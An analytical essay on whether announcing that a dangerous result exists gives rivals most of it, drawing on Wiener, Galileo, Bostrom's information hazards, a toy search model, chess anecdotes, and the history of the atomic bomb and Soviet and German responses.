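# Whether revealing that a dangerous result exists already gives away most of it

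## The claim that existence is most of the secret

Existence-only disclosure is the practice of announcing that one has obtained a result while withholding the method, the data and the result itself. People use it for dangerous results, such as a weapon, an attack on a widely used cipher, a way of making a virus spread more easily, or a hazard in an AI system. This middle course between full publication and silence is appealing because it warns the people who must prepare a defence without giving instructions to anyone who would misuse the result.

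An old objection holds that warning people about a dangerous result gives away most of the secret. After the warning, everyone has feasibility knowledge, meaning they know that the result can be achieved but not how. According to the objection, this is what a capable rival lacked. Rederivation, which means reaching the withheld result without access to the original work, then becomes mostly a matter of effort. The discoverer's lead time, the period before a rival also has the result, is therefore shorter than if the discoverer had said nothing.

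### Wiener's codebreaker

The mathematician Norbert Wiener put the objection most sharply in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he wrote to explain cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to general readers. In the revised edition of 1954, the argument appears in the seventh chapter, *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, much of which attacks the official secrecy of the McCarthy years.

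Wiener compares science to codebreaking, with nature as the text to be decoded. A codebreaker may not know whether a page of cipher holds any message, and senders exploit this by mixing in meaningless strings of characters. The most important thing the codebreaker can learn is therefore that the text is "not gibberish". Similarly, before anyone has built an atomic bomb, a physicist cannot be sure that the problem has a solution. Once he knows it does, his whole attitude changes, and he is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

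Wiener concluded that the only secret about the bomb the United States might have kept was that one could be built, and that it had given this away freely. He thought scientific ability and laboratories were so widespread that others anywhere in the world could do the rest in "merely a few years". He also thought a law of nature was about the worst thing to try to keep secret. A rival who fails to steal the documents or bribe the staff can still run the experiments.

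Wiener gives no measurement to support the fifty per cent. He doesn't compare scientists who had the news with scientists who lacked it, or say whether the figure is a percentage of years, money, ideas or something else. It seems to be a figure of speech, although he had a formula he could have used. Earlier in the same book, he measures the information in a message by the negative logarithm of its probability, so a more probable message carries less information. This quantity is usually called surprisal, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A rival who gave the bomb a 1 per cent chance of being possible would get about 6.6 bits from the news that it works, while one who gave it 90 per cent would get about 0.15. By Wiener's own measure, the value of the news depends heavily on how likely the hearer already thought the bomb was, so a flat fifty per cent for everyone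 cannot be right.

### Galileo's reply

Galileo Galilei had to answer this objection long before the atomic bomb, in *The Assayer* (1623), because a critic writing as Lothario Sarsi had called the telescope Galileo's "foster child". By his account, Galileo was in Venice when he heard that a Fleming had presented Count Maurice of Nassau with a glass that made distant objects look near. He heard nothing more. He went home to Padua, solved the problem the first night, built an instrument the next day, and took a better one to Venice six days later.

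Some would say, he goes on, that he could never have succeeded without knowing the goal was real. He grants that the news gave him the will to work on the problem, and that without it he might never have thought of the matter, but he insists that it did not make the invention any easier. He reached the answer by elimination. A single glass could not do it, since a flat one changes nothing, a concave one shrinks what one sees, and a convex one enlarges it but blurs it. So the device needed at least two, and since a flat glass would add nothing to either of the others, the combination to try was a convex with a concave.

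The account is his alone, and he had every reason to play down the help. He also relied on the news more than he admits. He knew from the report that the device was a glass, so he didn't have to consider other kinds of device. Eliminating candidates is also far more worthwhile when one knows that something on the list must work, since otherwise they may all fail.

Galileo's last argument is harder to dismiss. Archytas reportedly made a dove that flew, and Archimedes a mirror that lit fires at a great distance. If being certain of a result helps so much, Galileo mockingly replied, Sarsi should be able to build both. Few readers will fully believe those stories, and fewer could have built a flying dove in 1623 even if they did. Knowing that a result exists therefore helps only if the hearer believes the report and has the means to act on it.

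The authorities who refused a patent on the telescope thought it impossible to keep its construction secret for long, according to *A mass of innumerable stars*, a Google Arts & Culture exhibit from the Museo Galileo in Florence. In those same days, another spectacle-maker, in Middelburg, declared that he could build one too. This is a weak precedent for the claim that existence is most of the secret, though, because an inventor who sells telescopes also gives rivals telescopes to take apart.

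### Idea hazards and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss these questions. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

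Under the same heading, he makes a more cautious version of Wiener's claim, without giving a percentage. He writes that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible is sometimes valuable information, and that it can make it more likely that somebody will try to copy the achievement and succeed.

Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that people create by pointing to something potent that is already known or knowable. An adversary looking for the best way to do harm has countless options to search through, and anyone who draws attention to a few especially potent ones shortens that search. This is close to what Galilei conceded. He had not been thinking about telescopes, so he had no doubts for the news to overcome.

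Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is worth having and invest more in it. Existence-only disclosure can carry the same risk, because a discoverer who announces a result but withholds the method tells everyone that the result is real and that an expert thinks the method is too dangerous to share.

Calling an announcement an idea hazard doesn't settle whether to make it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer written for a group concerned with existential risk, points out that a hazard is a risk of harm, and the harm may never come. Its author adds in the comments that some information poses a real hazard and is still worth sharing on balance.

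### How much an announcement can contain

"Announcing a result" can mean disclosing very different amounts. A scale from least to most revealing helps show the differences, with the telescope as the example.

| Level of disclosure | What the holder reveals | The telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That someone has obtained the result | There is an instrument that makes distant things look near |
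| Performance figures | How well, how fast or how cheaply it works | It makes a tower three miles away look one mile away |
| General approach | The principle or the kind of means | It uses two glass lenses, one convex and one concave |
| Method | Steps that a competent person could follow | The curve of each lens, the spacing, how to grind the glass |
| Finished artifact | The thing itself | A telescope to examine and take apart |

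Wiener's claim is only about knowing that a result exists. Bostrom's idea hazard also covers knowing the general approach. For example, "a bomb is possible by fission" reveals the approach as well as the possibility of a bomb. People often confuse these two kinds of knowledge when they argue about secrecy, and so take evidence that knowing the approach helped a rival as evidence that knowing only that the result existed helped. The news Galileo received also included both, since the word "glass" revealed part of the approach.

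### The argument step by step

Wiener never sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction runs:

1. Rivals doubted that the thing was possible.
2. They believe the announcement.
3. Doubt was their main obstacle, and the work that remains is within their reach.
4. Therefore the announcement gives away most of the result.

Some rivals may have had no doubt for the announcement to remove. If they already expected success and had started work, the news changes little. Other rivals may never have considered the question. They had no doubts either, so the first premise is strictly false of them, yet the announcement may matter enormously, as it did to Galilei, because it gives them a reason to look. The argument needs a separate premise about attention to cover them.

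The second step fails if rivals do not believe the claim. The decoy messages in Wiener's example work because codebreakers cannot tell them from real ones, and *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* counts bluff among the ordinary techniques of secrecy. A government might announce a weapon it does not have in order to frighten an enemy or to lead the enemy's scientists into fruitless research. Honest discoverers also make mistakes. A rival should therefore discount a claim made without evidence, and discount it less as the evidence improves. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a warning, because evidence that convinces defenders the danger is real also convinces rivals.

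The argument depends most on its third premise, which makes two claims. The first is that doubt was the rival's main obstacle, ahead of money, materials, equipment and skill. The second is that the rival can overcome the obstacles that remain. Wiener defended the second claim by pointing to the wide spread of talent and laboratories, and he dismissed the belief that the Americans had some special "know-how" as "touching". But much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from one another and never fully write down, so a rival who lacks it can't get it from an announcement.

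Some evidence suggests that know-how matters more than Wiener allowed. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield summarises a study he and his colleagues published in 1981, which examined how much it cost and how long it took to legally imitate 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. In a substantial share of those cases, this was because the innovator had a technical edge that patents did not disclose and outsiders could not easily acquire. That edge often came from long experience with related products.

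### What "most" could mean

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure "most of the result". At least three measures are possible, and they can lead to different answers about the same announcement.

One way to measure how much the news gives away is the share of time it saves a rival, (T₀ − T₁)/T₀, where T₀ is the number of years the rival would need without the news and T₁ the number with it. Another is the share of cost saved, (C₀ − C₁)/C₀, where C₀ and C₁ are the rival's spending in the same two cases. A third is the rise in the probability that the rival ever succeeds, from p₀ to p₁. Wiener's "fifty per cent of his way" sounds most like a share of time or effort. Bostrom's remark about demonstration concerns probability.

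News that a weapon exists can affect the time, cost and chance of success of building another very differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state would need ten years and $1 billion to build a certain weapon, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It then hears that another state has the weapon and starts a crash programme, which takes four years, costs $1.5 billion and has a 90 per cent chance of success. The news has cut the time by 60 per cent and raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, but the cost has gone up by half. The time should matter most to someone deciding how soon to have a defence ready, while anyone hoping that poor groups cannot afford the work should look at the cost.

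For a rival who would never have begun without the news, T₀ has no finite value and the share of time saved is meaningless, so only the change in probability can measure the effect of the news. This also resolves much of the disagreement between Wiener and Galilei. Galilei could be right that the news made the problem no easier once he started working on it, even if there would have been no telescope in Padua without it.

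All three measures compare a history with the announcement to one without it, and only one of the two ever happens. If a rival succeeds four years after the announcement, observers know T₁, but they can't tell from it how much the announcement helped. Wiener's own chapter describes a case that illustrates the problem. During the war, an integral equation of a kind he had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects, and secrecy kept each from learning what the others had done. Making the results available in all three took the equivalent of three independent discoveries and a delay of six months to a year, or probably more. Wiener told the story to show how secrecy harms the side that practises it. But if one project had announced its success, without details, a few months before another succeeded, the second success would have looked like proof that knowing a solution exists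 is most of the secret, even though the second project would have solved the equation anyway. Observers can also underestimate an announcement's effect. A rival who takes fifteen years after an announcement may have gained a great deal from it, if the alternative was forty years or never.

Mansfield's figures are about the closest thing to a measurement. On average, imitating a product cost about 0.65 of what the innovator had spent and took about 0.70 of the time, a saving of roughly a third on each. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. These imitators knew far more than that the product was feasible, because it was generally already on the market. If a finished product saves about a third, Wiener's half for existence alone looks high as a general rule. The comparison is rough, though. Mansfield includes the cost of building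 plant and starting up manufacture and marketing, which no announcement could reduce much. Few people can have doubted that most of these products were possible, so news of them would have removed less doubt than news of the bomb did. For 14 of the 48 products no imitator had yet appeared, and the figures are the innovating firms' estimates. Mansfield also uses the innovator's time and cost as the baseline, but testing Wiener's claim would require the time and cost of the same rival, with the same staff and laboratories, had it never heard the news.

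## What it is worth to know that a problem has an answer

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much an announcement helps a rival who doubted that the result was possible.

### A search through ten approaches

A rival has a list of ten approaches to a problem. At most one of them works, and if one does, it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Trying an approach takes c, in money or months of work, and shows whether it works. Success is worth 20c. Before any announcement, the rival thinks the probability that one of the ten works is p.

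If something does, the rival finds it after 5.5 trials on average, because (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5. If nothing does, the rival pays for all ten trials. A full search is therefore worth

20c × p − [5.5c × p + 10c × (1 − p)] = (24.5p − 10)c.

Suppose a rival can try ten equally promising approaches, one at a time, at a cost of c each. Solving the problem is worth 20c, and the rival thinks there is a probability p = 0.2 that one of the ten works. The expected prize is then 4c and the expected cost 9.1c, so a full search loses 5.1c on average. A shorter search would also lose money on average, because even after nine failures the tenth approach would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of working, and it would need 5 per cent to cover its cost. A sensible rival therefore doesn't start. If someone then announces that one of the ten works, and the rival believes it, the search is worth 20c − 5.5c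 = 14.5c. The rival now starts and is sure to succeed, although the announcement didn't reveal which approach works.

The break-even prior is 10/24.5, or about 0.41. A rival at p = 0.9 is well above it and was searching anyway. If the announcement is true, the list already contained a working approach, and this rival would have found it after the same 5.5 trials on average without the news. The rival no longer has to fear wasting ten trials, but that could happen only if no approach worked, in which case an honest discoverer would not have made the announcement.

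| Rival's prior p | Value of a full search before the news | Surprisal of the news | What the news changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5.1c | 2.3 bits | The rival starts, and succeeds |
| 0.4 | −0.2c | 1.3 bits | The rival starts, and succeeds |
| 0.5 | 2.25c | 1 bit | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 12.05c | 0.15 bits | Nothing |

Surprisal ranks these rivals correctly but misses the jump between the second and the third. The news surprises both almost equally, yet it raises one's chance of success from zero to certainty and leaves the other's unchanged. In this model, Wiener's fifty per cent could only be an average over both kinds of rival.

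Suppose the rival instead gets a hint that the answer, if there is one, is among five particular approaches. For someone who already knows that a solution exists, this hint provides exactly 1 bit of information and cuts the average search from 5.5 trials to 3. The rival at p = 0.9 gains far more from the hint than from news that a solution exists. The rival at p = 0.2 still doesn't search, though the decision is close, because searching five approaches at that prior loses 0.6c on average. News of existence therefore affects whether a rival starts and keeps going, while a hint mainly affects how long the search takes, so a bit of one can't substitute for a bit of the other.

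The break-even point also depends on how much the rival wants the result. If the prize is worth V times the cost of one trial, the break-even prior is 10/(V + 4.5). A government that values success at 100c will start at any prior above about 10 per cent, so the rivals who want a result most are the least likely to have been waiting for news that it exists. The news also doesn't help a rival pay for trials. A rival who can afford only three has a 30 per cent chance of success, even if it fully believes the announcement.

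### When the obvious approaches have failed

If ten approaches are equally likely to work, a researcher who starts has no reason to stop, because each failure makes every remaining approach a little more likely to be the right one. In practice, researchers do stop, partly because they try the most likely ideas first and are left with the unlikely ones.

Suppose seven of the ten approaches are obvious and three are odd. If a solution exists, there is a 90 per cent chance that it is among the obvious seven. A rival who puts the chance that a solution exists at p = 0.5 tries all seven, and they fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one of the odd three works is now 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent. The rival would expect to lose about 1.1c by trying them, and so gives up.

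An announcement at this point raises the probability that an answer exists from 9 per cent to 100. Each odd approach now has a one-in-three chance, the rival needs two more trials on average, and going on is worth 18c. The announcement would have carried 1 bit of information at the outset and now carries about 3.5. It now also directs the search to the odd approaches, because the rival's own failures have ruled out everything else. An experienced rival who has given up may therefore gain more from a bare announcement than a newcomer does.

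This inference depends on the rival having tested the obvious approaches properly. If it made a mistake in one that would have worked, the announcement will lead it to waste time on unusual ones. The rival may also never have thought of the approach that works. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which mathematicians discuss an AI's solution to a famous problem about points in the plane, expects more successes of this kind, with AI "revealing unexpected connections". Knowing that such a solution exists gives a rival reason to search beyond the usual approaches, but still leaves it with many possibilities to try.

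The Jacobian conjecture illustrates how much a short announcement might redirect people. It concerns polynomial maps, which move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The conjecture is that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Eminent mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs that turned out to contain errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Several independent mathematicians have since verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

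Alpöge published the formula itself, so nobody had to rederive it. Had he announced only that the conjecture was false, people could have stopped trying to prove it and looked for a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place. That would have saved them real work, but mathematicians already knew what a counterexample would have to look like, and they still wouldn't have known which of infinitely many formulas to try. Announcing only that the conjecture was settled would have revealed even less, because people wouldn't have known whether it was true or false.

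### Assuming that the answer is yes

Computer scientists distinguish between decision problems, where the task is to determine whether a solution exists, and search problems, where the task is to find one. This distinction gives a more general reason why knowing that a solution exists need not shorten the search for it.

Suppose a program is guaranteed to find a solution within an hour if one exists, and anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Its owner doesn't need to be told that a solution exists before running it. The owner can assume there is one and run the program for an hour. If it hasn't found a solution by then, none exists, and the owner has lost only an hour of running time.

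The same reasoning limits how much work any short message can save in a computation. A solver who receives no message can try all 2^k possible messages of k bits, so a k-bit message can cut the work by a factor of 2^k at most. The one-bit hint in the ten-approach model comes close to this limit, since it nearly halves the search. One bit of news about whether an answer exists falls far short of it, because "no" requires no search, so trying both values takes no more work than trying "yes" alone.

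Knowing that a problem has an answer can be little help in finding it, and everyday cryptography depends on this. Anyone who uses the encryption system RSA publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Every attacker knows that the primes exist, but if they are large enough, an attacker with an ordinary computer still can't find them, because nobody has published a fast way to do it.

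Many answers about existence can together reveal a whole solution. Imagine a puzzle with 100 switches and a list of conditions that their settings must satisfy together. There are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, far too many to try. Now suppose that an oracle will answer any question of the form "does a solution exist?", but only with yes or no. The solver first asks whether the puzzle has a solution at all. If it does, the solver turns the first switch on and asks whether a solution still exists. The switch stays on if the answer is yes, and otherwise the solver turns it off. The solver repeats this for each remaining switch and has a complete solution after 101 questions.

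This procedure is a search-to-decision reduction. It works because the solver chooses each question based on the answers so far. With ten approaches, four well-chosen questions are always enough. A public announcement answers only the first question. A discoverer who goes on to answer questions about whether the method needs a particular material or technique is acting more like the oracle.

### Dantzig's homework

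News that a problem has an answer probably matters more to people than to programs, partly because people get discouraged. The usual example is the American mathematician George Dantzig, later famous for linear programming, a method for planning the best use of limited resources.

In *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986), Dantzig says he came to Berkeley in 1939 and, during his first year, arrived late to a class given by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. He copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. They were famous unsolved problems in statistics. A few days later he handed in his answers and apologised for taking so long, since the problems "seemed to be a little harder to do than usual". About six weeks after that, Neyman woke him on a Sunday morning by banging on the door, bringing an introduction he had written for one of the solutions.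 Others have embellished the story. In one version that the fact-checking site Snopes reproduces, a student solves an equation on a test, and the professor tells him that mathematicians have been trying to solve it without success since Einstein.

The familiar moral of the story is that Dantzig would have failed had he known the problems were unsolved. In the interview, he attributes this moral to a minister's sermon about positive thinking and doesn't say whether he agrees. He called the minister's published version of the story "a bit garbled and exaggerated but essentially correct".

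Even if the moral is right, Dantzig believed much more than that the problems had answers. He thought a teacher had set them for the class, which implied that a student could solve them in reasonable time with what the course had taught. A rival who hears that a government laboratory has built something after years of work has no such assurance about difficulty or method. Dantzig was also an unusual student. He had taken few statistics courses, but he estimated that his father had given him more than ten thousand geometry problems while he was at school.

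Around 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald was about to publish a paper that solved the second problem when someone pointed out that its main result was already in Dantzig's thesis. Wald sent Dantzig the page proofs, and the two published the paper jointly. Wald had evidently solved the problem without mistaking it for homework. And people don't tell stories about students who mistook an open problem for homework and failed to solve it.

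### A signal at the chessboard

Chess comes closer to a pure existence signal, because someone can tell a player that a winning move exists without naming it. In *A history of cheating in chess (4)*, Friedel (2012) describes a game in Las Palmas in December 1996 between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and Viswanathan Anand. On move 20, Kasparov thought for a long time about pushing a pawn, couldn't make it work and played something else. Friedel, who had been following the game with a computer, told him after it ended in a draw that the pawn move would have won, and Kasparov protested that he had seen it.

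Years later, Kasparov claimed that if Friedel had been able to come in and signal "now!", he would have worked out the move and played it. This fits the case in the model where a rival has examined the right approach and dropped it. But Kasparov made the claim after he knew the move. The day after the game, he had talked about what he could have done with a computer to check the lines for him, which is much more help than a one-word signal.

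Friedel tells another story in which the signal did come. At a dinner in London in 2011, Kasparov was advising a table of guests who were playing against a team of grandmasters. When the grandmasters made a mistake, he said only "wow", by his own account. Friedel and Rachel Reeves, a politician and former girls' champion, then found a bishop sacrifice in less than a minute. Some of the grandmasters thought he had been too generous with his advice. They had a point, since the table learned from "wow" both that there was something to find and when to look for it.

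Help can be worth much more when it comes at the right moment. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two chess programs of modest strength play each other while a program stronger than any human occasionally chose a move for White. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, and each average came from a million games. White averaged about 0.51 without help. One strong move at a random moment left the average almost unchanged at 0.512, and five moves at random moments raised it to only 0.585. One strong move at a well-chosen moment raised it to between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on how the moment was chosen.

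In Keren's experiment, the helper always supplied the move too, so the results cannot separate the value of knowing that a strong move exists from the value of having it. Adding a condition in which the helper only signals that a strong move exists, and the weaker program then spends extra time thinking, would separate the two. The value of the signal alone would probably depend on the player's skill. Kasparov was skilled enough to finish the calculation, but a weaker player might know that the position contains a strong move and still not find it.

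### Experiments on persistence

Psychologists have tested part of the claim. Payne and Duggan, in *Giving up problem solving*, ran three experiments with water-jar problems, in which people try to measure out a given quantity using jars of fixed sizes. The participants knew the true odds that a problem was solvable, but the problems under study had no solution. People worked longer when the odds were higher, and also when the problem had more possible states to explore. This is good evidence that belief in a solution affects persistence, but experiments on unsolvable problems can't show how often persistence leads to a solution.

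Knowing that a problem has an answer can also make people less persistent if they expect to be given the answer. In *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) had students at a Canadian university solve anagrams with several solutions each. Some knew that they would see the answers after giving up, and others did not get the answers. Across four experiments, they found that expecting to see the answers can reduce persistence. A discoverer who announces a result may therefore give some rivals a reason to wait by promising the details in three months, but not if the discoverer intends never to publish them.

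Knowing that a solution exists may help AI models less than it helps people. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested language models on elementary problems, some of which had been altered to have no solution. Without special prompting, no model scored above 15 per cent on the unsolvable problems, and the models often made up an answer. The test used early-2025 models and school-level questions, so the result may not apply to current models or to research. But if a solver treats every problem as solvable, its p is already close to 1, and news that a solution exists can add little.

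Persisting longer doesn't always help, either. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes AI agents working on a set of mathematical research problems. They spent eight hours on one problem using a single line of attack. After a prompt to identify what kind of problem it was and list other levels at which to attack it, they found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes. Nobody needed to know the answer to write that prompt. News that a solution existed would not have helped the agents if it had merely kept them on their original line.

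All this is thin evidence for how much knowing that a solution exists raises a solver's chance of success. A direct test would give comparable solvers the same hard problems, tell only half the solvers that someone had found solutions, and compare how many succeeded and how quickly. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) contains 110 once-open research problems that now have solutions and could be used to test AI models this way. For 76 of them, the evidence of a solution dates from after June 2026, so a model frozen before July could not have been trained on it. An experimenter could run the same model twice on each problem, with the same amount of computing, and tell it that a solution exists in only one of the runs. Further runs in which the model can choose when to stop would show whether this information makes it work longer and whether the extra work finds anything.

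## The atomic bomb: was feasibility its main secret?

Wiener's own example was the atomic bomb, so his claim should hold best there. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. How much the news from Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb depends on what the Soviets had doubted beforehand.

Few physicists doubted that a bomb was possible in principle. Fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy, became public in January 1939. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the prospect of a hugely destructive bomb was common knowledge that year, but that nuclear physicists thought the next generation would have to build it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says the doubt was about how many resources a bomb would require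 and whether it would take years or decades. He compares a government's position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and a bid that is too low wins nothing. A government that knew a bomb was feasible knew that a large enough bid would win.

### Two chief secrets

Scientists who had worked on the bomb made Wiener's argument before he did, and some made it before Hiroshima. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the Franck Report (1945) to the Secretary of War. They predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. If international control was out of reach, they saw a strong case for delaying the demonstration, because other nations would then enter the race reluctantly, without definite knowledge that the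 "thing does work". They also gave the argument against delay, which was that other nations might soon know about the American work anyway, and waiting would then gain nothing and add to mistrust.

In the autumn of 1945, after the bombing, Time magazine quoted a group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, who said the "greatest secret" about the bomb was that it could be developed successfully. They added that the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, had revealed the "most essential secret" by describing the route the work had to follow.

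The Chicago scientists named two chief secrets, which correspond to different levels of disclosure: that a bomb worked (the existence of the result) and the route to it (the general approach). Wiener's version included only the first. The American government published the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, so a rival without spies had only those six days to work from news of the bombing alone.

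Even the first day's news revealed more than the bomb's existence. President Truman's statement of 6 August gave the power of the bomb, the two billion dollars the project had cost and the 125,000 people it had employed at its peak. A government that already believed a fission bomb was possible but feared unlimited costs may have learned more from those numbers than from the explosion.

During the war, officials worried that an enemy might recover an unexploded bomb and learn from it. In *Heisenberg's Dresden story* and a companion post, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting about where to use the first bomb. The group favoured a Japanese fleet in harbour, in water too deep for easy salvage if the bomb failed to explode. They also thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it.

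### How long the lead would last

If feasibility had been the main secret, the American lead should have been short once that secret was out. Many of the scientists expected a short lead, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not. Most of the forecasts below come from *How Long Until Armageddon?*, in which the historian Michael Gordin collected them from hearings, letters and archives.

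| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 |
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago, autumn 1945 | Two to five years | 1947–50 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves to the House, October 1945 | Five to twenty years | 1950–65 |
| Groves to the Senate, November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
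| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA, September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

Groves also gave the War Department an estimate of up to ten years in September 1945, so he offered three ranges in three months. Time's *Science* column reported that he had told a Senate committee 20 to 60 years, which doesn't match the Senate testimony that Gordin quotes. These estimates were little help to officials who had to plan on them. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September 1945, allowed for anything from four to twenty years.

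Groves and the scientists disagreed mostly about how much work would remain once a country knew that a bomb was possible. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what Groves heard when he consulted the companies that built his plants. A DuPont official said that Soviet mechanics at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery pound until it was ruined. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like the American one at Hanford, even if they had the basic plans. A vice-president of Union Carbide estimated ten years for a different type of plant, half of them for a single component. By 1948 Groves was telling the public that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with the complete blueprints.

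Groves also had a reason for his long estimate that he couldn't discuss in public. He had secretly tried to buy up the world's uranium, and by Gordin's figure he controlled 97 per cent of the known supply. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013), Wellerstein says that this was the main basis for the estimate. It may also help explain why, as Gordin noticed, people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts.

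The Soviet test fell inside the Chicago group's range and well outside the one Groves gave the Senate, but Gordin argues that the scientists were hardly right for the right reasons. The shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviets most, much as Groves had expected. But Groves had not accounted for Stalin, who could force an exhausted economy to build a bomb however much the population suffered. Neither side's published reasoning allowed for espionage.

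The predicted dates also kept getting later. Gordin found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and that few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Even a perfect forecast would estimate only T₁, the time a rival needs after hearing the news. Nobody in the table estimated how long the Soviets would have taken if the Americans had never revealed the bomb.

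### The news at Farm Hall

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. On the evening of 6 August, an officer told Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, about the bomb, and Hahn told the others. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, did not believe it. He asked whether the word "uranium" had come up and suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. He began to take the report seriously only after the BBC gave more details at nine o'clock.

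The Germans had had earlier hints. In a letter written twenty years later, which Wellerstein reproduces, Hahn recalled that he and his colleagues had noticed that foreign publications on fission had stopped, and had concluded that other countries were working in secret. None of them thought anyone could finish a bomb during the war, and he remembered how astonished they were to learn otherwise.

Heisenberg had even received something like an announcement. By his own account, an official asked him in the summer of 1944 about a report that the Americans were threatening to drop an atomic bomb on Dresden. When he first told the story, at Farm Hall, he said he had answered "with complete conviction" that it was impossible. He later said he had answered that it was possible, and by 1964 he was saying he had called it extremely unlikely. Wellerstein suspects that he changed the story to save face.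 The report had little effect because Heisenberg didn't believe that anyone had carried out the enormous industrial effort a bomb would need. He was right, since the Americans were still a year away from having one.

After Hiroshima, Heisenberg had to believe that a bomb existed, and he went back to the theory. On the night of 6 August he explained to Hahn how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need, but his estimate was many times too high. Eight days later, he gave the other internees a lecture with a much better theory and a roughly correct amount, fixing an error that he had apparently missed in years of work.

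This is the best evidence for Wiener in the history of the bomb, but historians disagree about what it shows. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg had understood the theory during the war and kept it from the German authorities. If so, the news taught him little physics. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who annotated the transcripts in *Hitler's Uranium Club* (1996), took the first wrong estimate to mean that Heisenberg had never worked the problem out properly. Bernstein's reading fits the unguarded conversation of 6 August better, but even if he is right, Heisenberg knew more than that the bomb existed. By the time of the lecture he had a week of newspapers, with figures for the bomb's power and the size of the American effort. He was also one of the best physicists alive, and he was correcting a calculation, not building a bomb. He had no uranium-235,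 and the German project had never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

### Moscow already knew

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a stronger conclusion from the silence Hahn had noticed. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for reactions to his paper. He found none, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start at once. Flyorov's letter is from 1942, though Ord dates the Soviet inference from the journals to 1940.

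By going quiet to protect their secret, the Americans revealed that they had one. Such silence is weaker evidence than an announcement, though. Flyorov could infer that capable people thought the work worth hiding, but they would have thought so whether or not a bomb turned out to be practical. Hahn's group went no further than that. Soviet agents had also been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, so Flyorov's letter wasn't Moscow's first warning. In September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, and nobody can say with confidence how much Flyorov influenced that decision.

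Scientists also missed useful information that was already in print. In 1940 Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of how well graphite slows neutrons, which matters for building a reactor. The Germans had made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and never found their mistake, although the correction was available in an American journal. The Soviets overlooked a 1940 American article that bore on plutonium, the other material that can be used to make a bomb. They turned to it about three years later, after spies had told them that plutonium was important.

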